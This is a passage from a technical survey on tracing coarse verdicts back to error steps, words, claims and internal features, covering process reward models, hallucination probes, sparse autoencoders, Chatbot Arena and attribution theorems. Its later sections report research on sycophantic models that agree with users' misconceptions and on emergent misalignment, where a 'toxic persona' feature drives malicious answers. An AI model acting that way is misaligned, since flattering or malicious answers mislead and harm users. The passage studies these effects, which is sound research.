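The first two rows repeat the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found. Copied verdicts were much worse for locating errors but much better for picking, this time by almost five points. With the break-and-repair rule, training on verdicts alone located errors about as well as ordinary training on step labels. In the last row, using both kinds of labels worked better than using either alone, which suggests that they contain different information.

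The third row is less surprising because the verdicts contained more information than a plain check of the answer would have given. They came from a dataset whose creators had ranked the solutions with another reward model and kept only those with high-confidence labels. Gan and colleagues note that this removes some solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the highest score, an F1 of 85.2, using a different approach. Its reward model is a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model that writes out its thoughts about a solution. The model was trained by reinforcement learning on only 3,200 examples, with labels for the outcome but not for which steps were wrong.

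But a capable model can find errors without any training for the task. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues asked general language models to name the first wrong step. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. Models have improved a great deal since then. So an F1 of 85.2 after training on 3,200 verdicts doesn't mean that the verdicts contained the locations of the errors. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* identifies the model's existing reasoning ability as a key source of the result. It also names two limits. A model can use shortcuts to guess the verdict without checking the steps, and in some tasks the outcome has little to do with the quality of the process.

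### Wrong words in translations

Machine translation provides a similar test at the level of words. People often rate a translated sentence with a single number, but translators correcting it need to know which words are wrong. In 2021, the Eval4NLP workshop held a competition on this problem. Teams received sentences, machine translations and one quality score for each translation. Their systems had to predict the score and rate how much each word contributed to a low score. The organizers compared these word ratings with the words that human annotators had marked as errors.

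In the main track, teams could not train on word labels. For their entry, Treviso and colleagues took language models pretrained on text in many languages, trained them to predict sentence scores, and then tried several ways to trace a score back to the words. The best method combined the attention weights with the size of the vectors that the attention passes on. The approach also gave strong results for language pairs that had no training scores.

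The competition mainly measured how well a system ranked the words within a sentence, which is easier than the ProcessBench task. For a ten-word translation with two wrong words, one of the measures counts how many of the two words the system ranked as most suspicious are wrong. Choosing at random would find 20% of the errors on average. The system needs no cutoff because it doesn't have to decide how many errors there are, or whether there are any.

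Later studies supported the basic finding. *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction* (Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras, 2022) showed that explanations drawn from models trained on sentence scores can be used to detect wrong words. *The Inside Story* (Rei and colleagues, 2023) compared such explanations with errors marked by professional annotators and errors the researchers had inserted on purpose. It concluded that the sentence scores of leading evaluation models draw on information about specific wrong words.

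Translation suits this kind of inference. The model has the source sentence, so a word that doesn't correspond to anything in it stands out. The same words also recur in thousands of sentences with different neighbors, which helps separate their effects.

### False claims in answers

Factual errors are harder to find this way because the text often contains no sign of them. A wrong date, for example, looks like a right one, so a detector has to use knowledge stored in a language model, usually by reading the model's internal activity at each token.

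In *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025) train a hallucination detector on labels for whole answers. Through multiple-instance learning, the detector learns to select the tokens that most strongly suggest an error and classifies the answer based on them. This improved the detection of wrong answers on four sets of questions. But detecting wrong answers, like picking good solutions in mathematics, only requires judging whole responses, so the improvement doesn't establish that the selected tokens are the false ones.

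Like the detector that flags hedges, such a detector could do well on whole answers without finding the false parts, for example by recognizing obscure subjects that the model usually gets wrong. To rule this out, a test needs answers that mix true and false claims about the same subject, with the false spans marked. A detector that finds the false parts should score the false spans higher than the true ones in the same answer. The difficulty of the question can't explain that difference, because both kinds of span come from an answer to the same question.

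### Where the successes come from

Models had much of their ability to locate errors before they were trained on verdicts. Yuan and colleagues used an ordinary language model, not trained on their verdicts, to pick solutions by the probability it assigned them, and it picked a right answer 45.8% of the time. Training on the verdicts raised this only to 50.4%. Existing ability could also explain the high scores in tests of error location by models that nobody had trained for the task. Verdicts may mainly teach a model to apply its knowledge of mathematics or languages to judging. If so, the method should work worst where the model has no more knowledge than the person asking.

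Varied data should also help, because a method can attribute a bad verdict to one step only if the other steps sometimes appear without it, but the evidence here is more mixed. When Yuan and colleagues gave their model more solutions per problem, its picks improved more than when they gave it more problems. This is expected, since solutions to the same problem share many steps and differ in others. However, replacing half of the solutions with ones from a different model didn't help, and neither did adding general questions or programming tasks.

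The successes also involve errors with a definite location. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives a clear example, using a verifier that checks whether a list of formal logical statements correctly expresses a problem stated in words. The researchers changed a single statement in each of a set of correct lists. One version of the verifier was trained only to detect that something was wrong, but the researchers could locate the changes by tracing its decision back to its internal activity. Another version was trained to score the list after each added statement, and the largest drop in its score located all 150 changes.

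Errors in ordinary responses are rarely this easy to locate. ProcessBench also selects for errors with a clear location, because it excludes solutions when too few experts agreed on the first wrong step. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions it kept, the first three experts all agreed on only 48%. Some errors are omissions, such as a case that a proof never considers. The experts had to assign these to a step too, though several steps could be reasonable choices. In such cases, a method that picks a different step from the experts may still have identified the error correctly.

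## Can approval of responses be assigned to internal features?

When a method attributes a proof's failure to one step, an expert can check that claim by reading the step. Claims about internal features are harder to check because raters see only the model's text, not its internal activity. If raters seem to like a feature, they must be responding to something in the text that accompanies it, and two models with different internal activity would get the same rating for the same words. Researchers still want to link verdicts to features because such a link could help them predict what training on the verdicts will reinforce.

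### How researchers find features

At each layer, a language model represents every token by an activation, which is a list of often thousands of numbers. A linear probe is a list of weights θ that turns the activation aₜ at token t into one score:

score at t = θ · aₜ

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Researchers choose a concept, such as falsehood, and fit the weights to labeled examples so that the score is high when the concept is present.

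A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a longer list z, in which nearly every number is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(W·a + b), a ≈ D·z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b and D so that the rebuilt activation closely matches the original and z has few nonzero entries. Each entry of z is a feature. A researcher or, more often, another language model names each feature by reading texts in which its value is high.

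An autoencoder with 30,000 features produces 15 million values for a 500-token response, but the response has only one verdict. The analyst therefore has to pool each feature's values over the tokens into a single number. Even before pooling, it is uncertain which part of the text a feature's value reflects. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that each token's activation already contains information from the tokens before it, so a feature that is high at a period may concern the whole sentence.

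Features also tend to occur together, and the list of features depends on which autoencoder researchers choose. Robinson used the census's fixed categories, but a larger autoencoder, or one trained on other text, would divide the same activity into different features.

### Regressing preferences on features

The usual analysis predicts the choice between responses A and B from the differences in their pooled values:

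P(A preferred to B) = σ(β₁·d₁ + β₂·d₂ + … + β_k·d_k)

where d₁ is the first feature's value in A minus its value in B, and so on. This is ecological regression. The pooled value plays the part of a group's share of a district, and the fitted weight β plays the part of the group's rate of support. As in Goodman's regression, a single weight for all responses requires the constancy assumption.

Researchers often describe the results in stronger terms. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) calls features positive or negative according to how their values correlate with human preferences. One positive feature concerns ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. The correlation doesn't show that raters were rewarding ethics, because responses that discuss privacy may also be more careful or better written.

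*SparseRM* (2025) selects features of Google's Gemma 2 model that separate preferred from rejected answers. On a test of common misconceptions, four of the top ten features concerned whether statements were correct, which the paper interprets as evidence that the model has developed internal mechanisms for judging answers. But another of the ten represented "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". A feature can be selected because it is more common in one class of answers than the other, regardless of how the model uses it.

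### When length and detail rise together

Suppose that whenever one response is 100 words longer than another, it also contains two more details. Raters pick the longer response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. If each extra 100 words is worth β_L and each detail β_D, then

β_L + 2β_D = 1

These data violate the rank condition, so they determine only this sum. The table gives three solutions and what each predicts for comparisons not in the data.

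| β_L | β_D | 100 more words with 2 more details | 100 more words, same details | 2 more details, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| −1 | 1 | 73% | 27% | 88% |

Raters in the last row dislike long responses but tolerate them for the details. Training a model to write longer answers for these raters would make it worse.

Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation still makes their separate weights hard to estimate. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.99 between two features multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, so the analyst needs about 50 times as many responses to estimate each weight as precisely as if the features were uncorrelated. Their combined effect remains easy to estimate.

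### Style in Chatbot Arena

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for one. The site ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry regression that gives each model a strength. In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style measures: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, the measure was

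(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token lead therefore counts for 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500.

Length had by far the largest effect. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

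These traits are easy to count, so it is clear what the regression measured. The equation also includes a separate strength for each model, so a model that is both better and wordier than its rivals doesn't by itself create an effect of length. Variation among one model's answers remains a problem. When a model explains its reasoning, the answer may become both longer and better. The regression then attributes some of the explanation's effect to length, and the corrected ranking penalizes models that explain more. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give this example themselves and call their analysis observational.

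Adding more traits doesn't remove the difficulty. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, but Arena acknowledges that answers with a positive tone may also be better answers.

### Do raters reward flattery?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked whether human preferences encourage models to tell users what they want to hear. They sampled 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 traits, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a regression to predict the human choice from these comparisons.

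A model that predicted which of two responses would be preferred from their traits was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. A single trait changed a response's probability of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive traits, though not always first, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

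The study had a mild version of the length-and-detail problem. GPT-4 had judged separately whether a response matched views the user had stated and whether it matched views the user had only implied. The estimates for these two traits were the most strongly correlated of any pair (−0.3), so a higher estimate for one tended to go with a lower estimate for the other. Sharma and colleagues thought the separate effects might be unreliable and reported only the combined effect.

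The statistical model favors small effects by penalizing the sum of their absolute sizes, but this penalty cannot determine how to divide credit. If two traits always occurred together and had a combined effect of 0.2, a split of 0.2 and 0 would incur the same penalty as 0.1 and 0.1.

An average effect can also hide opposite reactions. Suppose users are right in 80% of conversations, and raters favor agreement by 10 points when the user is right and penalize it by 10 points when the user is wrong. The average effect of agreement is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6 points, even though these raters penalize flattery every time. A separate weight for truthfulness would account for some of this, but a purely additive regression cannot represent an effect of agreement that changes sign depending on whether the user is right.

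*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that something like this happens in practice. It examines three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and takes into account whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but validation often had the largest advantage where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that the data favor agreement in particular cases, depending on the subject and the instructions to raters, and do not reward flattery everywhere.

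Sharma and colleagues also had more direct evidence. For each of 266 misconceptions, they asked crowdworkers to choose between a persuasive response that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. People usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable response higher 45% of the time. This shows that a judge can rate a false, agreeable response above a true one. But the researchers had selected each agreeable response from 4,096 attempts for its high score from another preference model. It was therefore also unusually polished, so the experiment doesn't isolate agreement as the reason for the preference.

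A preference for agreement also doesn't fully explain why models are sycophantic. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and some forms of sycophancy increased during that training. When the researchers instead used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three forms they measured decreased.

### Letting an autoencoder choose the traits

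Sharma and colleagues had to choose in advance which traits to examine. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a sparse autoencoder to find them. An OpenAI model separate from the chatbot converts each whole response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The autoencoder works on the difference between the two embeddings in a pair and doesn't use the chatbot's own activations. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.

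For each feature, a language model reads five pairs with large values and describes how the responses differ. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the resulting labels correlate significantly with the feature's values. They then fit a separate regression for each feature, controlling for the difference in word count. They exclude questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to reveal correctness.

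| Dataset | Feature's description | Change in predicted win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (the data Sharma and colleagues used) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

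Across seven datasets, the features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a trained reward model did. In one dataset where annotators explained their choices in writing, at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method therefore found traits that raters often mention, which a regression on arbitrary features would not have done.

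The sustainability result shows how a strong correlation can mislead. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was often irrelevant to the question. A reward model might still learn to penalize sustainability even when it is relevant. Movva and colleagues say that their features may not cause preferences, but that a model can learn from the correlation whether or not they do.

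When features are fitted one at a time, a feature can look important only because it overlaps with another. For example, LMArena users voted against responses that avoided sexual content, but this could be because they disliked refusals. Movva and colleagues checked this by controlling for refusals and by removing pairs with explicit refusals, and the effect of avoiding sexual content persisted.

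The number of features was a compromise. On Community Alignment, 24 of 32 features were distinct, compared with 72 of 128. Using more features did not improve predictions of preferences across the datasets, so with the same data and accuracy, one analyst could report a single dislike of "vague answers" where another reports three narrower dislikes.

Movva and colleagues also reversed the verdicts on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, then trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). This is strong evidence that those pairs were making the reward model unsafe. But in such pairs one response typically refused while the other supplied the harmful content, so the experiment cannot distinguish a dislike of refusals from a liking for the content.

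### Applying a response-level probe to tokens

Internal probes also need a rule for combining token scores into one score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several. Consider two responses of 100 tokens. In the first, one token in the middle scores 10 for falsehood and the others score 0. In the second, every token scores 0.2. The first response scores higher if the rule takes the maximum, but the second scores higher if it takes the mean.

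| Pooling | First response | Second response | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.2 | Every token counts equally |
| Maximum | 10 | 0.2 | One bad token is enough |
| Softmax, which favors high scores | 9.96 | 0.2 | High-scoring tokens count most |
| Last token | 0 | 0.2 | The final activation summarizes the response |

Mean pooling ranks the second response as worse, while maximum and softmax pooling rank the first as worse. A compromise is to average over neighboring tokens and take the maximum of those averages, which assumes that one bad stretch is enough to make a response bad.

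Attention pooling learns which tokens to weight. It has one set of weights, q, that decides how much each token matters and another, v, that decides what the token contributes:

response score = Σ wₜ · (v · aₜ), where wₜ = exp(q · aₜ) / Σ exp(q · a)

The second sum covers all the tokens in the response. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses several such pairs of weights at once. Attention pooling can approximate either an average or a focus on a few tokens, so it makes the weakest assumption about aggregation. It also makes a token's credit hard to interpret, because a token can have a large wₜ but contribute nothing if v · aₜ is zero, and because wₜ depends on the other tokens in the response.

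Mean pooling makes it easy to draw a heatmap of token scores, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does, but response labels don't fully determine those scores. Suppose some direction in the activations has the value +1 throughout the first half of every response and −1 throughout the second half. Adding that direction to the probe raises all the early scores by 1, lowers all the late ones by 1 and leaves every average unchanged. The two probes therefore give every response the same score but highlight different tokens. This is the same ambiguity as in potential shaping, here in a probe's token scores. Training usually selects one of these probes by favoring small weights, but the labels don't support that choice over the others.

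No pooling method works best for every task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), last-token pooling worked best for detecting environmental content in text, while max pooling worked best for social issues and corporate governance. *Follow the Features* (2026) used autoencoder features to select training examples. The resulting model scored 2.24% on a test of instruction following with last-token pooling and 1.96% with mean pooling, compared with 1.45% for the reference model. A small advantage on a downstream task is weak evidence that a trait is located at the last token.

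### Tests on longer answers and marked spans

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) explains why averaging features over tokens can make training harder. Its detector of false answers computes many learned features at each token, takes each feature's maximum over the response, and adds up the maxima with learned weights. If a feature is active at only a tenth of the tokens, averaging dilutes it. In the simplest case of the paper's theorem, where every feature is this sparse and the strongest token also has the largest activation, the squared gradient is at least 1/0.1² = 100 times as large with maximum pooling as with averaging.

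On long answers in which annotators had checked names and other specific details against the web, the detector did better than probes that read a fixed token, and as well as or better than mean pooling. On short answers, it was competitive with the multiple-instance detector of Niu, Haddadi and Pang, but it added only about 0.5% to the time needed to write a response, while the other took 7 to 34 times as long. These results are for whole responses. Because different features can have their maxima at different tokens, a response can get a high score even if the detector would not classify any single token as false.

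*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probe directions for truthfulness and sentiment at the last token, then used them to score every token and took the maximum score. Accuracy fell in every comparison. This is evidence against training a probe at the end of a response and then reading its scores in the middle. The paper did not test probes fitted on all tokens, and it notes that the result doesn't count against them.

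*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for detecting claims that a supplied text doesn't support, and compares detectors on answers with the unsupported passages marked. The best probe ranked an unsupported character above a supported one 76% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The characters it flagged overlapped with the marked ones by about 61%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. A language model trained as a judge ranked characters about equally well and reached an overlap of 69%. On the same ranking measure, the best probe scored 88% on whole answers from a different dataset. The comparison is between kinds of detectors, and gives little evidence of how well a probe trained only on verdicts on whole answers would locate errors.

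Labels on spans can also leave open which tokens are wrong. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains token probes on labeled names, dates and other entities. In "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be wrong, yet the label covers the whole phrase. The paper therefore adds a training term that applies the rule "bad if any part is bad" within each span, so only the highest-scoring token in a false span needs to be flagged.

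### What feature attributions cannot reveal

Suppose approval comes from a reward model we have full access to, rather than from human raters. Attribution methods divide the model's output among its inputs, which can be tokens or the values of internal features. Two popular methods are SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

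*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

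The problem arises even with one input. Let x be the amount of detail in a response, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the reward at 1 minus the reward at 0. Here are three possible reward models.

| Reward as detail increases | Attribution to detail | Effect of a little more detail |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1, then continues rising | 1 | Reward rises |
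| Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays there | 1 | No change |
| Rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls through 1 at x = 1 | 1 | Reward falls |

The attribution correctly gives the difference from the baseline. But a developer deciding whether to add more detail needs the last column, which the attribution does not determine.

The general theorem makes two assumptions. The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighborhood of interest. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the behavior in question near the current input with simple bent lines elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do. For any local behavior and any attribution value, there is then a model that has both. It follows that any test based only on the attribution satisfies

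specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correctly detecting the behavior, and specificity is the guaranteed rate of correctly reporting its absence. A coin flip achieves 50% for both, and by the theorem, no complete and linear method can guarantee a better trade-off.

This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained network might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several datasets and tested whether attributions predicted the effect of raising or lowering an input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input did better on tables of data, but not on images.

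The theorem doesn't rule out attribution when the model is linear, and it doesn't apply to plain gradients, which reliably predict the effect of a sufficiently small change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, which the theorem doesn't rule out either.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a theorem for correlated features, with a computer-checked proof. If two features have opposite orders of importance in equally good models, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete all at once. In the example of length and detail, one model could use only length and another only detail. An explanation must then change its ranking when we switch models, be wrong about one of them, or leave the two features unranked.

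### Rewriting one attribute twice

If the judge is a reward model, an experimenter can have a language model rewrite responses to change one attribute, then score them again. But the rewrites usually change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting each response twice.

Suppose we want to estimate how starting a review with a vowel affects its reward. The effect should be about zero. Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the typos, and the reward stayed at −5.6.

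| Comparison | Apparent effect of the vowel |
|---|---|
| Original minus first rewrite | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 |
| Second rewrite minus first rewrite | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 |

Both rewrites have clean spelling, so the side effect cancels out. When the researchers increased the number of typos, the estimates from a single rewrite and from comparing the two groups of reviews moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

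The correction is unbiased under two assumptions. The side effects must be the same on average in both directions, as when GPT-4o fixes typos whichever opening it is writing. They must also contribute separately to the reward, so that a typo lowers it by the same amount in either kind of response.

Rewriting for length could violate the first assumption. A model that lengthens a response often adds detail, and one that shortens it may remove detail. Rewriting twice doesn't cancel this side effect, because it reverses direction along with length. The result would again combine the effects of length and detail, unless the instructions specified padding. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the attribute being measured depends on the instructions.

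Even so, their corrected estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness on real reward models were much smaller than the estimates from simple comparisons. The reported bias toward long responses may therefore be mainly an artifact of those comparisons. The corrected estimates are better evidence about reward models than any of the regressions, because they compare the same response with and without the attribute. They aren't evidence about raters, who may value something that the reward model doesn't capture. To learn about raters, an experimenter would have to show them the two rewrites.

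### Changing a feature inside the model

Steering changes the internal feature itself. While the model writes, software adds a multiple of a direction v to its activations:

aₜ → aₜ + c·v

A positive c strengthens the feature and a negative c weakens it. To remove the feature, the software subtracts the part of the activation that lies along v. The direction v can come from an autoencoder or a probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, for example, steers with the weights of its attention probe.

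If a model behaves differently on the same prompts with and without a change to an internal feature, the change caused the difference. Correlation cannot establish this, because a probe may detect a by-product of the behavior. Fujikawa and Sato cite a study that identified a small group of neurons related to false statements and made such statements more or less frequent by changing the neurons' activity.

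Persona features are a prominent recent case. In 2025 researchers reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this effect *emergent misalignment*. OpenAI researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after such training. Several features that the training had strengthened were associated with morally bad characters. Strengthening one of them, which they called a toxic persona, made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained model behave better.

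This is good evidence that the feature helps control the behavior, but it is not evidence that anyone approved of a toxic persona. The training examples contained bad code, and the malicious answers were a side effect of the training. A developer who called the features that training strengthened "what the feedback rewards" would have reported a preference that nobody had expressed.

Anthropic researchers took a similar approach in 2025 with persona vectors. They prompted a model to display a trait, such as sycophancy, in some responses and avoid it in others. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each response and used the difference between the averages for the two sets as the direction. Adding the sycophancy direction to the model's activations made it more sycophantic. This doesn't show whether raters would have preferred those responses. The work of Sharma and colleagues suggests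 that this depends on what the user believes and how easy the mistake is to spot.

An experimenter could test how steering a feature affects approval by having a model answer the same prompts with and without steering, then asking raters to compare the answers without knowing which is which. If raters chose the steered answers 60% of the time, steering would have produced text they prefer, but perhaps because of a side effect such as greater length. The experimenter would need to check what else had changed and, if necessary, rewrite the answers to match in those respects. The steering strength c matters too, since pushing a feature far beyond its normal range may produce text that the model would never write on its own.

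If removing a feature has no effect, that also doesn't show that the feature plays no role. When two features can each produce a polite tone, the tone may remain after one is removed, just as a medical answer with two disqualifying errors is still unacceptable after one is corrected.

Researchers can also steer the reward model while it scores a fixed text. If strengthening a feature raises the score, the score depends on that feature. Keeping the text fixed avoids the side effects on wording, but it also means the experiment can't be done with human raters, who would see two identical responses.
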